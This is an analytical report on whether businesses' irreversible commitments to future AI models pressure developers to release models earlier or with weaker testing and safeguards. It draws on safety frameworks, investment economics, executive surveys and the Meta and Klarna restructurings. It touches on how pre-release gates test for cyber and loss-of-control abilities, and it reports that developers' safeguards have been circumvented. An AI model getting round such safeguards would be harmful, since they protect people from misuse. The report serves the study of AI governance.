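# How customers' irreversible bets on future AI models put pressure on developers to release them

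## What the claim says, link by link

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models and sell consumers and businesses access to them. Some of those businesses now cut staff, redesign work or sign contracts because they expect a better model soon, and they lose money if it comes late. The safety claim is that these customers push the developer to release the model sooner, or with weaker protections, than it would otherwise have chosen.

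### What businesses buy

Some business customers pay by the token, a fragment of text roughly the size of a short word, and others sign a contract with the developer. Inter Capital's *Meet the father of Claude*, an investor's guide to Anthropic, lists pay-per-token access as the company's largest sales channel, with no minimum commitment. Large customers tend to sign for a year, according to the programmer Simon Willison in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) estimated, before Anthropic published its accounts, that businesses provided 80% of its revenue and that more than 1,000 customers had contracts above a million dollars a year.

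A company that signed a one-year contract in April 2026 saw several new models released before it ran out. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on April 16, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 a week later. By late October, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was discussing Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), and on November 10 Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (Willison, 2026). Newer models can also cost more. GPT-5.5 had twice the list price of GPT-5.4, and Willison estimated that Opus 4.7 cost about 1.4 times as much as Opus 4.6 in practice.

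### Between a trained model and its release

After training a model, a developer keeps it in-house for a time before releasing it to customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides the path to release into research, when staff keep the model in a sealed computing environment; internal deployment, when they test and monitor its behavior inside the company; and external deployment, when outsiders get it.

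The developers write their own rules for this path and publish them as safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that have followed. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on these frameworks. The core of each framework is its safety gates, which are tests or rules that a model must pass before the developer releases it, or releases it more widely.

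OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows how a developer can decide whether a model is safe enough to deploy. OpenAI sorts dangerous abilities into tiers, with separate scales for cyberattacks, for biological, chemical and similar weapons, and for loss of human control. At the top cyber tier, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Before deployment, staff run tests that measure stand-ins for these abilities and compare the scores with levels they fixed in advance. Staff weigh the scores alongside other evidence, such as experts' attempts to break the model, and come to what OpenAI calls "a holistic judgment". OpenAI says it "may" bring in outside evaluators but does not commit to doing so. If the remaining risk is too high, the company does not deploy the model until it has added enough protection.

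That protection consists of safeguards, which are restrictions on a released model: refusals, filters, monitoring, or limits on who may use it. The gate comes before release and often requires safeguards, which stay with the model afterwards. Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that this rating triggered a demand for stronger safeguards. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes Anthropic telling prospective investors that its own safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented".

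Management makes the final decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership approves or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the result. Anthropic relies on written risk reports, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for external review of them. Anthropic says that since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, has been able to request such a review and must approve the reviewers. The US government also runs a review, but it is voluntary.

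Before a release, developers use their own judgment to decide how much testing is enough, whether outsiders take part and how much remaining risk to accept. Pressure could influence any of those decisions without anyone breaking a rule. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. The claim about customers concerns whether developers are willing to do so.

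### The four links

The claim is a chain, and it needs all four of its links:

1. Customers make advance commitments, meaning costly steps that pay off only if a better model arrives.
2. These commitments raise the customers' stake in the model's early arrival.
3. That stake reaches the developer, as money or as complaint.
4. The developer then tests less, releases earlier or loosens safeguards.

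An insurer might close its office for disputed claims because its managers expect next year's model to settle disputes that today's model gets wrong. That closure is an advance commitment, whereas a one-year contract for today's model is not, because the insurer benefits from the contract immediately. A commitment is more irreversible the more the cost of undoing it exceeds what the firm could recover. The insurer can reopen the office if it only moved the claims staff to other work, but it probably can't afford to if it dismissed them and gave up the lease. This link fails if few firms make such commitments, or if firms that cut jobs and mention AI are cutting them for some other reason.

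With the office closed, each month without the new model costs the insurer money in backlogs and temporary staff. Trade reporters already describe safety work as a source of delay, as when eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* warned of longer release cycles for business developers. But speed may not be the insurer's main interest. It has no staff to fall back on, so it needs a model that decides disputes correctly and stays available. A rushed model that the developer withdraws a month later could leave it worse off than a late one. The claim holds only if the insurer wants an early model more than a dependable one.

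The insurer then has to put pressure on the developer. It can take its money elsewhere or stay and complain, which social scientists call exit and voice. But a single customer may be too small for either to matter. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. At that rate, a customer paying a million dollars a year supplies about one part in 67,000 of the company's revenue. Pressure would have to come from very large customers, or from a great many smaller ones at once.

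How easily the insurer could switch developers also matters. When switching costs are high, the customer suffers from vendor lock-in, meaning it depends on one developer and its threat to leave is weak. A customer that depends on the frontier, by contrast, needs the best available model, whoever makes it, and will go to the developer that ships first.

Customers also use both responses for reasons unrelated to speed. In June 2026 they were complaining about cost, and Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) pointed out that companies cutting their AI budgets could weaken Anthropic's revenue just as it prepared to sell shares. Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that its legal fight with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

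Finally, the pressure has to change the developer's decision. Each week that a developer holds a model back, it loses sales and customers. It can accept this cost of delay. It can also placate the insurer in other ways, such as offering a discount, engineers to help it get more out of the current model, or early access to a restricted version of the next one.

### Customers, rivals, investors and suppliers

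Demand-side pressure is pressure from customers to release a model. Developers face at least three other kinds of pressure, some of which appear in their own documents. OpenAI reserves the right in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) to adjust its safety requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as long as it publicly discloses the change and the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk. Anthropic's policy has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

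Investors also have an interest in the release date. Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* advised them to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow releases or limit what the company earns from its best models. But Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, says its managers have a legal duty to balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people whom the company affects and against its public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. Anthropic also needs revenue to meet its commitments to suppliers of computing power, which Mowshowitz puts at roughly $800 billion.

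These pressures are hard to separate because most of them show up in the same sales figures. A customer who leaves usually goes to a rival, and the loss slows revenue growth, which worries investors and leaves less money for computing. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% over the three months of its third quarter, which Mowshowitz calls disappointing by the company's standards. He attributes this to users' dislike of some recent models, data-retention terms that put people off, OpenAI's impressive Astra, and possibly a slow season. An executive who saw that figure and wanted to release a better model quickly would be responding to customers, rivals and investors together. Outside observers also tend to group these pressures. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, said that the length of the developers' safety efforts would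 depend on "market pressures" and on how hard it is to verify a model's alignment.

The claim also covers only part of demand-side pressure. Customers who are annoyed by a current model's refusals, for example, can press a developer to change it without having bet on a future model. If the developer gives in, it has responded to demand, but that isn't evidence about advance commitments.

### An earlier date, a weaker test, a looser safeguard

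People who say that a developer "rushed" a model may mean any of three things, and each calls for different evidence.

The developer may release the model earlier than it would have without committed customers. This is harder to see than an announced delay, because nobody observes the date the developer would otherwise have picked. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reported one such delay, which Anthropic announced on November 30, 2026.

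The test may have become weaker, with less time, fewer testers, or a lower standard for passing. But a shorter test is not always worse. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it was building automated evaluations to keep pace with more frequent model updates, while experts continued with slower "deep dives". Whether that weakened the testing depends on what the automated tests miss, which can't be judged from the number of days spent on them.

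Or the safeguard may have become looser. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* reports that after customers complained about refusals by the first versions of Fable and Mythos, Anthropic released updated versions that it said would intervene 85% less often on medical and biology questions. That figure could mean that Anthropic improved the filters, so that they let through harmless questions they used to stop and still catch the dangerous ones, or that it loosened them, so that more dangerous questions get through too.

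The three can also move in opposite directions. In early September OpenAI said it would soon release Astra broadly but would at first limit its strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers. A restriction like that can allow an earlier release. Such a release would look cautious to someone who tracked only safeguards but might look rushed to someone who tracked only dates.

### What would count as evidence

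Each link leads to different expectations, depending on whether it holds.

| Link | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Customers commit in advance | Firms take steps that are costly to undo and give a future model as the reason | Firms pay for what current models already do, on terms they can end |
| Commitment raises the stake in early arrival | Committed firms lose money while they wait, and press for a date | Committed firms rehire, make do with current models, or ask for reliability first |
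| The stake reaches the developer | Contracts mention future models; customers cut spending or complain to senior staff after a delay | Customers keep paying through a delay, or leave over price and quality |
| The developer gives way | Tests shrink, dates move up or safeguards loosen after customers press, and internal records give customers as the reason | The developer holds the model back at a visible cost, or the same changes appear where few customers have committed |

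Comparisons would be stronger evidence than single episodes. If the claim is true, a developer that depends on business customers should yield more to pressure to release models than one that depends on consumers, other things being equal, and the effect should grow as customers commit more. Safeguards should loosen first in the kinds of work where customers have committed most. If competition is the cause instead, changes should follow rivals' releases, whatever customers have committed.

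An announced delay doesn't rule out pressure from customers, because a developer that waits six weeks might have waited twelve if its customers had been less impatient. Shorter testing periods don't prove such pressure either, since competition or better tools could shorten them for years without customers' bets playing any part. Records of who asked for what before a release decision would best separate these explanations, but developers rarely publish them.

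## Why a company would reorganise around a model that does not exist yet

An insurer that closes its claims office because it expects a better model is making an investment. It pays severance and a lease penalty now and hopes to save money later. Economists who study such decisions would usually advise it to keep the office open until the model arrives, unless it has a particular reason to close early.

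### Why expected improvement usually means waiting

The simplest rule is to invest if the expected gains exceed the cost. That works if the company can get its money back, or if the chance will never come again. Otherwise the company holds a real option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to invest later, when it knows more. Investing uses up the option, so the gains have to cover the option's value as well as the project's cost. Dixit and Pindyck (1994) built a general theory of investment on this idea and applied it to hiring as well as machinery. McDonald and Siegel's *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1986) also covers scrapping decisions, which are closer to what the insurer is considering. In their simulations with reasonable parameter values, it was best to wait until an investment's benefits were twice its cost.

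Ben Bernanke, who later chaired the US Federal Reserve, argued in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980) that a firm should commit only if the cost of delay exceeds the probability that later news will show the commitment to be a mistake, multiplied by the expected size of that mistake. Possible good news doesn't affect this comparison, because a firm that waited can still invest when the news is good and has lost only the cost of the delay. A project with a very large expected profit can therefore still be worth postponing. Maoz credits this "Bad News Principle" to the version of the paper published in 1983.

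Bernanke's example is an economy that imports energy and faces a new cartel of exporters. Nobody knows whether the cartel will last. Firms can build machines that use a lot of energy or machines that save it, but they can't convert one kind into the other. Investment can collapse while firms wait to find out, even though either kind of machine seems better than leaving resources idle. The insurer similarly doesn't know whether it will need an organization built around people or one built around a model.

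Waiting is worthwhile only if the firm expects to learn something soon. With AI it usually will, because developers release several models a year and the insurer can try each one on old disputes, so the case for waiting is unusually strong.

In 1976, the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg applied similar reasoning to new technology. His *On technological expectations* argues that firms decide when to adopt an innovation partly by what they expect to come after it, so behavior that looks irrational if you assume technology won't change often makes sense once you know those expectations. A firm that expects a much better machine soon may not buy today's, because it could not recover the money if it bought too early. The insurer is deciding whether to prepare for something that doesn't exist yet, rather than whether to buy something that does, but preparation also costs money that it may not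 recover.

### A worked example

Suppose the insurer looks three years ahead and ignores discounting. Restructuring costs $10 million, and disruption costs another $2 million in the first year. The managers think there is a 60% chance that a better model will arrive by the end of that year. If one does, the new organization gains $12 million in each of the two remaining years; otherwise it loses $2 million in each. All figures are relative to leaving the office as it is.

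| What the insurer does and what happens | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts now; model on time | −12 | +12 | +12 | +12 |
| Acts now; model a year late | −12 | −2 | +12 | −2 |
| Acts now; no model | −12 | −2 | −2 | −16 |
| Waits; model on time; restructuring is instant | 0 | +2 | +12 | +14 |
| Waits; model on time; restructuring takes a year | 0 | −12 | +12 | 0 |

Suppose for now that a model that hasn't arrived by the end of year one never will. If the insurer acts now, it gains 12 with probability 0.6 and loses 16 with probability 0.4, an average gain of 0.8.

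The insurer could instead wait and restructure only once the model exists. If it could restructure overnight, with no transition loss, waiting would be worth 8.4, more than ten times as much as acting now, because the insurer would gain 14 if the model came and lose nothing if it didn't. But if restructuring takes a year, the insurer spends year two in disruption and has only year three to earn the money back. It breaks even at best, so waiting is worth 0 and acting now is slightly better.

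The expected loss from acting is 6.4 in both cases, because the insurer has a 0.4 chance of losing 16. When restructuring is slow, an insurer that delays avoids this loss but also gives up a 0.6 chance of gaining 12, which is worth 7.2 on average, slightly more than 6.4. The size of the possible gains matters here because waiting uses up the time in which the insurer could have made them. Bernanke's rule doesn't depend on their size, because waiting costs a fixed sum in his model.

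The result is sensitive to the probability that the model arrives on time. The insurer expects to gain from acting now only if that probability is above about 57%, and at 50% it expects to lose 2. Anyone who can shift the managers' estimate by ten percentage points, such as the model's developer, can change whether they should act now.

### Time, learning, rivals and investors

The reason technology executives give most plainly is that changes take time to produce results. Ramp, a financial technology company, writes much of its software with Anthropic's models. Ramp's chief technology officer, Rahul Sengottuvelu, said in Anthropic's mid-2026 interview *Office Hours* that the company tries to build for what will be available in three to six months. If you build for today's models, he said, "it might already be too late by the time you ship."

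Large companies take longer to adapt than software teams do, and even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has underestimated how much longer. InternetUA's *Сем Альтман про ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian report on a podcast interview, says that after GPT-4 came out in 2023, Altman expected traditional software companies to lose market share at once. They didn't, because customers kept buying from the suppliers they knew. The insurer therefore has reason to start early if its own restructuring will be slow, but it loses less by starting late if its customers and competitors are slow as well.

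Experience with current models may also help a company use later ones. *Investment in technological innovations* (Grenadier and Weiss, 1997) models a firm that faces a series of innovations without knowing when each will arrive or how profitable it will be. The firm may buy every innovation, skip one and buy the next, buy an early one and stop there, or wait for a new generation and then buy the previous one. Adopting early can be worthwhile because it makes the firm better able to benefit from later innovations. Sengottuvelu described something similar at Ramp, where staff give the current model hard problems to find out which ones it fails, and then try those on its successor.

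This is a good argument for using current models, but a weaker one for committing to future models in advance. The insurer can learn what a model gets wrong by running it alongside its claims staff, without dismissing them first.

A company may also commit early because it fears its rivals. The basic theory treats the option to wait as belonging to one firm alone, but a competitor that restructures first might cut its premiums and take the insurer's customers. Committing early can also discourage rivals from following. Smit and Trigeorgis note in *Quantifying the Strategic Option Value* that economists have long accepted that irreversible investments can influence competitors this way. Tobi Lütke, a co-founder of the online shopping platform Shopify, seems to take the threat seriously. InternetUA reports that he predicted 2026 would be remembered as the time when newcomers could take away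 any traditional business with products built on AI from scratch, and that he has been rewriting Shopify's architecture himself at night to stay ahead. Altman disagreed with him about the date.

If restructuring is instant, waiting is worth 8.4 to the insurer and acting is worth 0.8. Acting becomes the better choice only if, when the model arrived, rivals would take more than about 12.7 from an insurer that had waited, which is nearly all of the 14 it stood to gain. So unless competition is severe, slow restructuring probably explains an early commitment better than fear of being second does.

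Investors could favor early commitments too. If a company's share price rises when it announces job cuts, managers who own shares benefit before anyone knows whether the model will be good enough. They might then announce cuts that lose the company money on average, even if they don't believe their own forecast.

### What a late model costs a company that has committed

After the insurer restructures, its profit depends much more on when the model arrives. If the model is a year late, the insurer gains 10 over years two and three instead of 24. The delay costs it 14 and turns a profit of 12 into a loss of 2. An insurer that waited, and needs a year to restructure, loses nothing from the same delay, because even an on-time model would only have let it break even. The commitment created this difference, since both companies could have started with the same forecasts and the same interest in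 AI.

That difference is so large partly because the example stops after three years. With a fourth year of gains at the same rate, an on-time model would be worth 12 to the insurer that waited, and a year's delay would reduce that to zero. The committed insurer would still lose 14 from the delay. Companies that wait can therefore also want a model badly if they expect to use it for long enough or can restructure quickly. In the three-year example, a waiting insurer that could restructure instantly would lose 12 from a year's delay.

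In these longer or faster cases, the commitment adds only 2, the committed insurer's yearly loss while it has neither its old office nor the new model. This yearly loss is the figure to look for in real companies. It would be small for a company that had prepared some software and kept its staff, and large for one that was paying contractors to clear a backlog of claims. The committed company may also feel more urgency than is reflected in the totals, because it is losing money it used to make, while the other is still running its old business and missing out on an improvement.

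The example also suggests that committed customers have as much reason to want a dependable model as an early one. Suppose the developer releases the model on time but has to withdraw it after a year. The committed insurer gains 12 in year two and loses 2 in year three, the same total as if the model had come a year late. Each year without a working model leaves it 14 worse off than a year with one, whichever year that is.

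The customer should therefore accept some delay in exchange for reliability, though perhaps not very much. At that rate, a six-week delay costs it about 1.6. Six more weeks of testing would be worthwhile if they cut the chance of losing the model for a whole year by at least 12 percentage points. A customer that thought withdrawals were rare would want the model now. This calculation includes only harm to the customer. If a model works well for insurance claims but helps someone else carry out a cyberattack, the insurer bears little of the harm unless the developer withdraws the model as a result.

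### How developers encourage companies to plan ahead

Developers know that customers may prefer to wait, and they publicly argue against it. At a conference held by the data company Snowflake in June 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman said that "there's always a reason to wait for the next model," according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI's enterprise business surging, says Altman*. He advised chief executives to "just do it," the trade publication Cloud Wars reported. He also said that by the following year, models would be able to work out things that teams of people could not. In a Reuters video carried by The Manila Times' *OpenAI’s Sam Altman says 2026 will mark a breakthrough in AI-driven discovery* (2025), Altman promised a "step change" to companies that were prepared.

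At a Cisco event in 2026, Altman predicted a "subjective 10x improvement" in models during the year. TechRadar's *Companies that are not set up to quickly adopt AI workers* quotes a warning that unprepared companies would be "at a huge disadvantage." Altman added that preparing would take "a lot of work and some risk." *The rate of change has really been astonishing* (Moore, 2026) reports that he told an Amazon Web Services conference on December 1 that we might not be ready for what comes next.

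Anthropic has given more specific advice. Boris Cherny, who created its programming tool Claude Code, said on a podcast for startup founders that "we build for the model six months from now" and recommended that they do the same, according to a transcript in Versolexis' *Inside Claude Code with its creator Boris Cherny*. Cherny also conducted the interview with Ramp, which Anthropic published under the heading "Building for the model that doesn't exist yet", on a page with a button for contacting its sales team. In the interview, Sengottuvelu says that if a feature isn't working yet, a company can "just ship it and wait" for the models to improve.

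This is fairly direct encouragement to bet on future models, but most of these bets are easy to undo. Cherny was addressing people who write software, and said that no part of Claude Code had existed six months earlier. A team that rewrites everything twice a year can correct a wrong guess in its next rewrite. At Ramp, planning ahead often means building less now. Its engineers kept building workarounds for one model's weaknesses, then removing them when the next model made them unnecessary, so they learned to wait. This fits Rosenberg's reasoning. Sengottuvelu said they also had to keep the product working with today's models, or they wouldn't have a business.

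Altman's advice in 2025 came with a similar condition. He said the companies that win are those that try things quickly and limit the damage from their mistakes. Real-options theory supports this too, since a firm that makes a small bet it can abandon gives up very little of its freedom to decide later. Closing an office is harder to reverse. None of these executives told companies to dismiss people before a model arrived, but a manager could still take a forecast of tenfold improvement as a reason to do so.

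In *The next phase of enterprise AI* (2026), OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, writes that customers are asking how to reinvent their companies around AI, but also that there is a "capability overhang": models can already do far more than most companies use them for. If she is right, a company could restructure substantially around a model it has already tested. Its spending would look like a bet on the future to an outsider, yet it would lose little if the next model came late. Dresser has an obvious interest in selling current models, but a count of advance commitments would be too high if it included spending like this.

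### What economists know about announcing products early

Economists have long studied sellers that announce products before they can deliver them. *Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) examines goods that become more valuable as more people use compatible ones. Buyers of such goods may stay with an old technology because everyone else has it, even when a better one exists. An early announcement can prevent this by persuading some buyers to wait for the new product, so that fewer people are committed to the old one when the new one arrives.

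*Strategic Product Pre-announcements in Markets with Network Effects* (Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm, 2005) explains how the announcements in that economic model can do harm even though they are true. The buyers who wait are well informed and better off, but owners of the old product may be left with fewer fellow users, and later buyers who would have preferred it may also lose out. A truthful preview of an AI model could similarly harm people outside the transaction if it led customers to make commitments and those commitments led to weaker testing.

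Choi and colleagues also describe a real example from the 1990s. Dranove and Gandal found that the early announcement of DIVX, a rival to the DVD format, slowed the adoption of DVD.

Sellers may also lie about dates. *Vaporware* (Levy, 1996) models a company whose upgrade will be ready in period three, four or five, while customers don't know which. Customers start buying the company's existing product in the period before they expect the upgrade, because they want to be on the right network when it comes. A slow company therefore has a reason to announce an early date. If customers are trusting enough, the company announces period three whatever the true date is. If customers would take a missed date as a sign that the upgrade will come in period five, a company that will be ready in period four tells the truth, but one that will be ready in period five still lies and profits from the customers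 it wins before they find out.

Concern for its reputation limits how far a company will mislead buyers about future products. Choi and colleagues show that if a company launches only one product, buyers learn nothing from its announcement, because it would always want them to wait. If it expects to launch another, it may be honest to protect its credibility, and the companies with the best research have the most to protect.

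These economic models don't fit AI perfectly. One insurer gains little when another uses the same AI model, so the network effects are probably weaker than they were for video formats. Developers who charge by the token also lose sales when customers wait, which may be why Altman tells customers not to. Levy's model fits best, because its customers buy the current product for access to the next one, as a company does when it signs with a developer now because of what it expects next year.

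Reputation also holds developers to some announcements better than others. Customers can see when a developer misses a date, but they would struggle to show that a "subjective 10x improvement" hadn't happened. Vague forecasts are therefore safer for the developer. A date is more useful to a customer planning a restructuring, and once the developer has announced one, it has its own reputation to protect by meeting it.

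### Whether managers reason like this

Few managers probably work out the value of an option before they restructure. They may instead copy competitors or follow a chief executive who is enthusiastic about AI. In their study of why firms invest in new technological areas, McGrath and Nerkar observed that little empirical research had connected the financial theory of such decisions with research on how organizations behave.

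Even so, Weiss (1994), in *The Effects of Expectations on Technology Adoption*, tested Rosenberg's argument and found support for the claim that buyers respond to the improvements they expect. Managers can also follow the logic without the mathematics. Michael Levine, the chief financial officer of the digital-asset company Fireblocks, told Axios that "you can't make a three- or five-year bet in this space" because any developer might suddenly overtake the rest. That is an argument for keeping one's options open.

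The objection matters more for predicting how many companies will commit than for predicting what happens to them afterward. An insurer that closed its office because its competitors were closing theirs has the same backlog as one that calculated the odds, and loses the same 14 if the model is a year late. Managers who ignore the value of waiting will commit at worse odds than the 57% in the example, and more of them will end up waiting for a late model. But if habit slows companies down as much as Altman now thinks, many of them will never close the office.

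## What companies have committed so far, and how much of it can be undone

The most direct evidence that companies act on what they expect from AI is a survey reported in *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI’s Potential*, a Harvard Business Review article by Davenport and Srinivasan (2026). They surveyed 1,006 executives around the world in December 2025. According to *Your Boss Bets Your Job on AI*, Green's blog post about the findings, 60% of the executives said their organizations had already reduced headcount in anticipation of AI's effects, and another 29% had slowed hiring for the same reason. Only 2% had made large layoffs because of AI systems that were already producing results.

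Other surveys from about the same time suggest that far fewer than 60% of companies had made advance commitments.

### How many companies have cut jobs in advance

The Return on AI Institute, an advisory firm that Srinivasan runs, announced the survey's results again in March in a press release titled *Thirty Times More Companies Cut Headcount Because They Are Anticipating AI Value* (2026). The title compares the 60% with the 2%, but the 60% includes cuts of any size, while the 2% includes only large ones. Neither figure includes a company that dismissed 20 people because a working system had taken over their jobs, so the real ratio is probably smaller than thirty.

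It is also unclear how many of the 60% dismissed anyone. The press release says that nearly 90% of organizations "reduced or frozen hiring", which seems to combine the 60% with the 29%. *Expected AI gains prompt hiring freezes before returns are proven* (Bacudo, 2026) uses the same words for "almost 60%". These accounts all cover the same 1,006 executives, who were also the sample for the Harvard Business Review article, according to Srinivasan's *The six-stage journey*. If the 60% includes hiring freezes, fewer companies have cut jobs than the article's title suggests, and more of them could easily change course.

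The executives came from 11 countries and 32 industries, but the institute does not explain in its press release how it chose them. The survey's sponsor, Scaled Agile, sells AI training, and one of the main findings is that companies that train their staff get more value from AI. The findings on training therefore call for caution, though Scaled Agile has a less obvious interest in the findings on layoffs.

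The executives may not have been thinking of frontier models, either. ERP Today's *Companies Are Acting on AI Value They Haven't Realized Yet* reports that half of them named analytical AI, which companies use for forecasting and pricing, as the type that gave them the most value. Another 40% named rule-based automation, and only 9% named generative AI, which includes the chatbots and coding tools that Anthropic and OpenAI sell. The executives may expect more from generative AI than it gives them today, so these answers don't show that they were waiting for better forecasting software. But some of them probably were, and a delayed model release at Anthropic wouldn't hurt those companies.

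A larger survey, *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), had very different results. Of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, nine in ten said AI had had no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years. An earlier summary of the paper put the share at over 80%, and described the data as representative because the researchers had sampled different groups of firms separately in each country.

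The two surveys overlapped in time. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, which summarizes the larger one, dates the responses to November 2025 through January 2026. Part of the gap could come from differences in the questions. An executive who had cut staff in the hope of better AI might still say that AI itself had not affected employment, because the AI hadn't done anything yet.

But the same executives' forecasts are harder to reconcile with the earlier 60% figure. A company that has cut jobs in anticipation of AI should expect AI to lower its employment, unless it thinks it has already cut enough. Only about a fifth of firms expected AI to reduce their employment over the next three years. About 15% expected a reduction of less than 5%, and about 5% expected a larger one. About 60% expected no effect. The average forecast was a fall of 0.7%, or seven jobs at a company with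 a thousand employees.

The companies in the smaller survey may have been unusually large. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed corporate executives for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* and found that larger companies expected AI to reduce their workforces, while smaller ones expected modest growth. Advance commitments would then be uncommon among companies in general but more common among a developer's biggest customers, whose money matters most to it.

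Managers also expect more cuts than they make. McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* reports that 32% of respondents to a mid-2025 survey expected AI to reduce headcount at their organizations within a year. A year later, only 14% reported a reduction. Vanessa Parli of Stanford's institute for human-centered AI told CIO Dive that this had happened before. Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Leads to Retraining, not Replacing, Workers* (2025) describes research by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which found that very few firms had laid people off because of AI, although 13% of service firms expected to within six months.

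The disappointing result did not make McKinsey's respondents more cautious. In 2026, 39% expected staff reductions over the following year. If these managers were acting on their forecasts, many of them would now be short of staff, but most seem not to have acted. The 14% figure is probably a better guide than the 60% to how many companies have cut jobs because of AI, and it includes companies whose current tools already do the work.

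### Meta's Project OT

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, was one of the companies that did act on its forecast. In January 2026 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, met senior executives and planned a reorganization called Project OT, short for Organisation Transformation. AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) would take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees, and smaller groups of people would supervise the agents.

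Reuters uncovered the plan in August in *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), an investigation based on internal documents and people familiar with the project. Two of those people said executives had explored shrinking many teams by as much as 60%. A human-resources executive expected layoffs at least as large as those of three years earlier, when Meta cut about a quarter of its staff. Planners scheduled one wave of layoffs for May and another for November. Meta would also close open positions and push out people it considered poor performers.

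The plan also changed how the remaining staff would work. Meta executives had visited AI startups in Asia and admired how they were organized, according to Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI*, a summary of the Reuters investigation. They wanted to replace teams of 10 to 20 specialists with "pods" of three to five people, all titled "builder", with one manager overseeing 30 to 50 of them. By June at least 11 units had adopted pods.

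On the night of May 19, Zuckerberg called off planning for the November wave of layoffs. Meta went ahead with the first wave the next day, cutting about 8,000 jobs, a tenth of its workforce. It also moved 7,000 other employees to AI projects, according to a source quoted in Michigan Public's *Meta slashes 8,000 jobs as it pivots towards AI* (2026).

By then, internal data suggested that the agents were not raising productivity as much as Meta had hoped. Code changes to its internal platforms had increased by 220% in a year, but changes that reached users had increased by only 36%. Major technical and security incidents were up 40%, and staff spent 70% more time resolving them. A 36% increase would please most companies, but it looked poor at Meta because executives had planned for teams less than half their current size, with agents doing much of the work. It is also unclear from these figures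 how much of the shortfall was due to weak agents and how much to unhappy employees, who might have worked less carefully because they expected to lose their jobs.

In April, Meta began recording keystrokes and mouse movements on its US staff's computers to train its AI agents. Its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told employees they could not opt out. Many thought they were training their replacements. In Meta's internal survey, the share of favorable responses fell from 74% to 55%.

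Reuters could not establish why Zuckerberg changed course. Engadget's *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan* suggests that the reasons were disappointing agents and staff anger, and some investors were also asking what Meta had gained from its spending on AI. Meta told Reuters that the 60% figure came from the most drastic scenarios, which applied only to some teams and always allowed for moving people instead of dismissing them. It also said it had never assumed it would carry out every scenario.

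Zuckerberg told a staff meeting in July that the development of agents "hasn't really accelerated in the way that we expected" and that Meta's bets on its new structure had not yet succeeded, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. He said that when planning began, his top people worried that Meta would adapt too slowly, and executives were "super optimistic" about tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code. He now expected larger benefits within three to six months.

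Meta's reorganization is about as clear an example of an advance commitment as a company is likely to give. Meta reorganized because it expected agents to improve, but the improvement came late, and by then thousands of people had lost their jobs. At least part of the bet was on another developer's product.

But Meta had kept some of its freedom to stop. Because it had split the layoffs into two waves, it could look at the results in May before deciding about November, an approach real options theory would support. It later let some of the reassigned engineers return to their old teams. According to Reuters' *Zuckerberg says Meta made ‘mistakes’ in AI workforce shift* (2026), Zuckerberg wrote in a June memo that creating new roles had allowed Meta to shrink teams knowing that "we could transfer some people back".

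Meta is also an unusual customer because it develops AI models itself. It could put 7,000 people to work on AI, including producing training data, whereas an insurer that closed its claims office would have few such jobs to offer. If agents improve too slowly, Meta can try to improve its own. Meta canceled layoffs, moved people back and waited, and Politis' account describes no attempt to get Anthropic to release a better model sooner.

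### The reasons other companies gave

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, went further than Meta and then had to backtrack. According to Green, it eliminated about 700 jobs between 2022 and 2024, mainly in customer service, and gave the work to an assistant it had developed with OpenAI. At the peak, Klarna said AI was handling two-thirds to three-quarters of its customer conversations. But customers complained about robotic answers, and complicated problems took longer to resolve. The chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted the company had focused too much on cost and ended up with "lower quality". Klarna started hiring people again and kept the assistant for simple questions.

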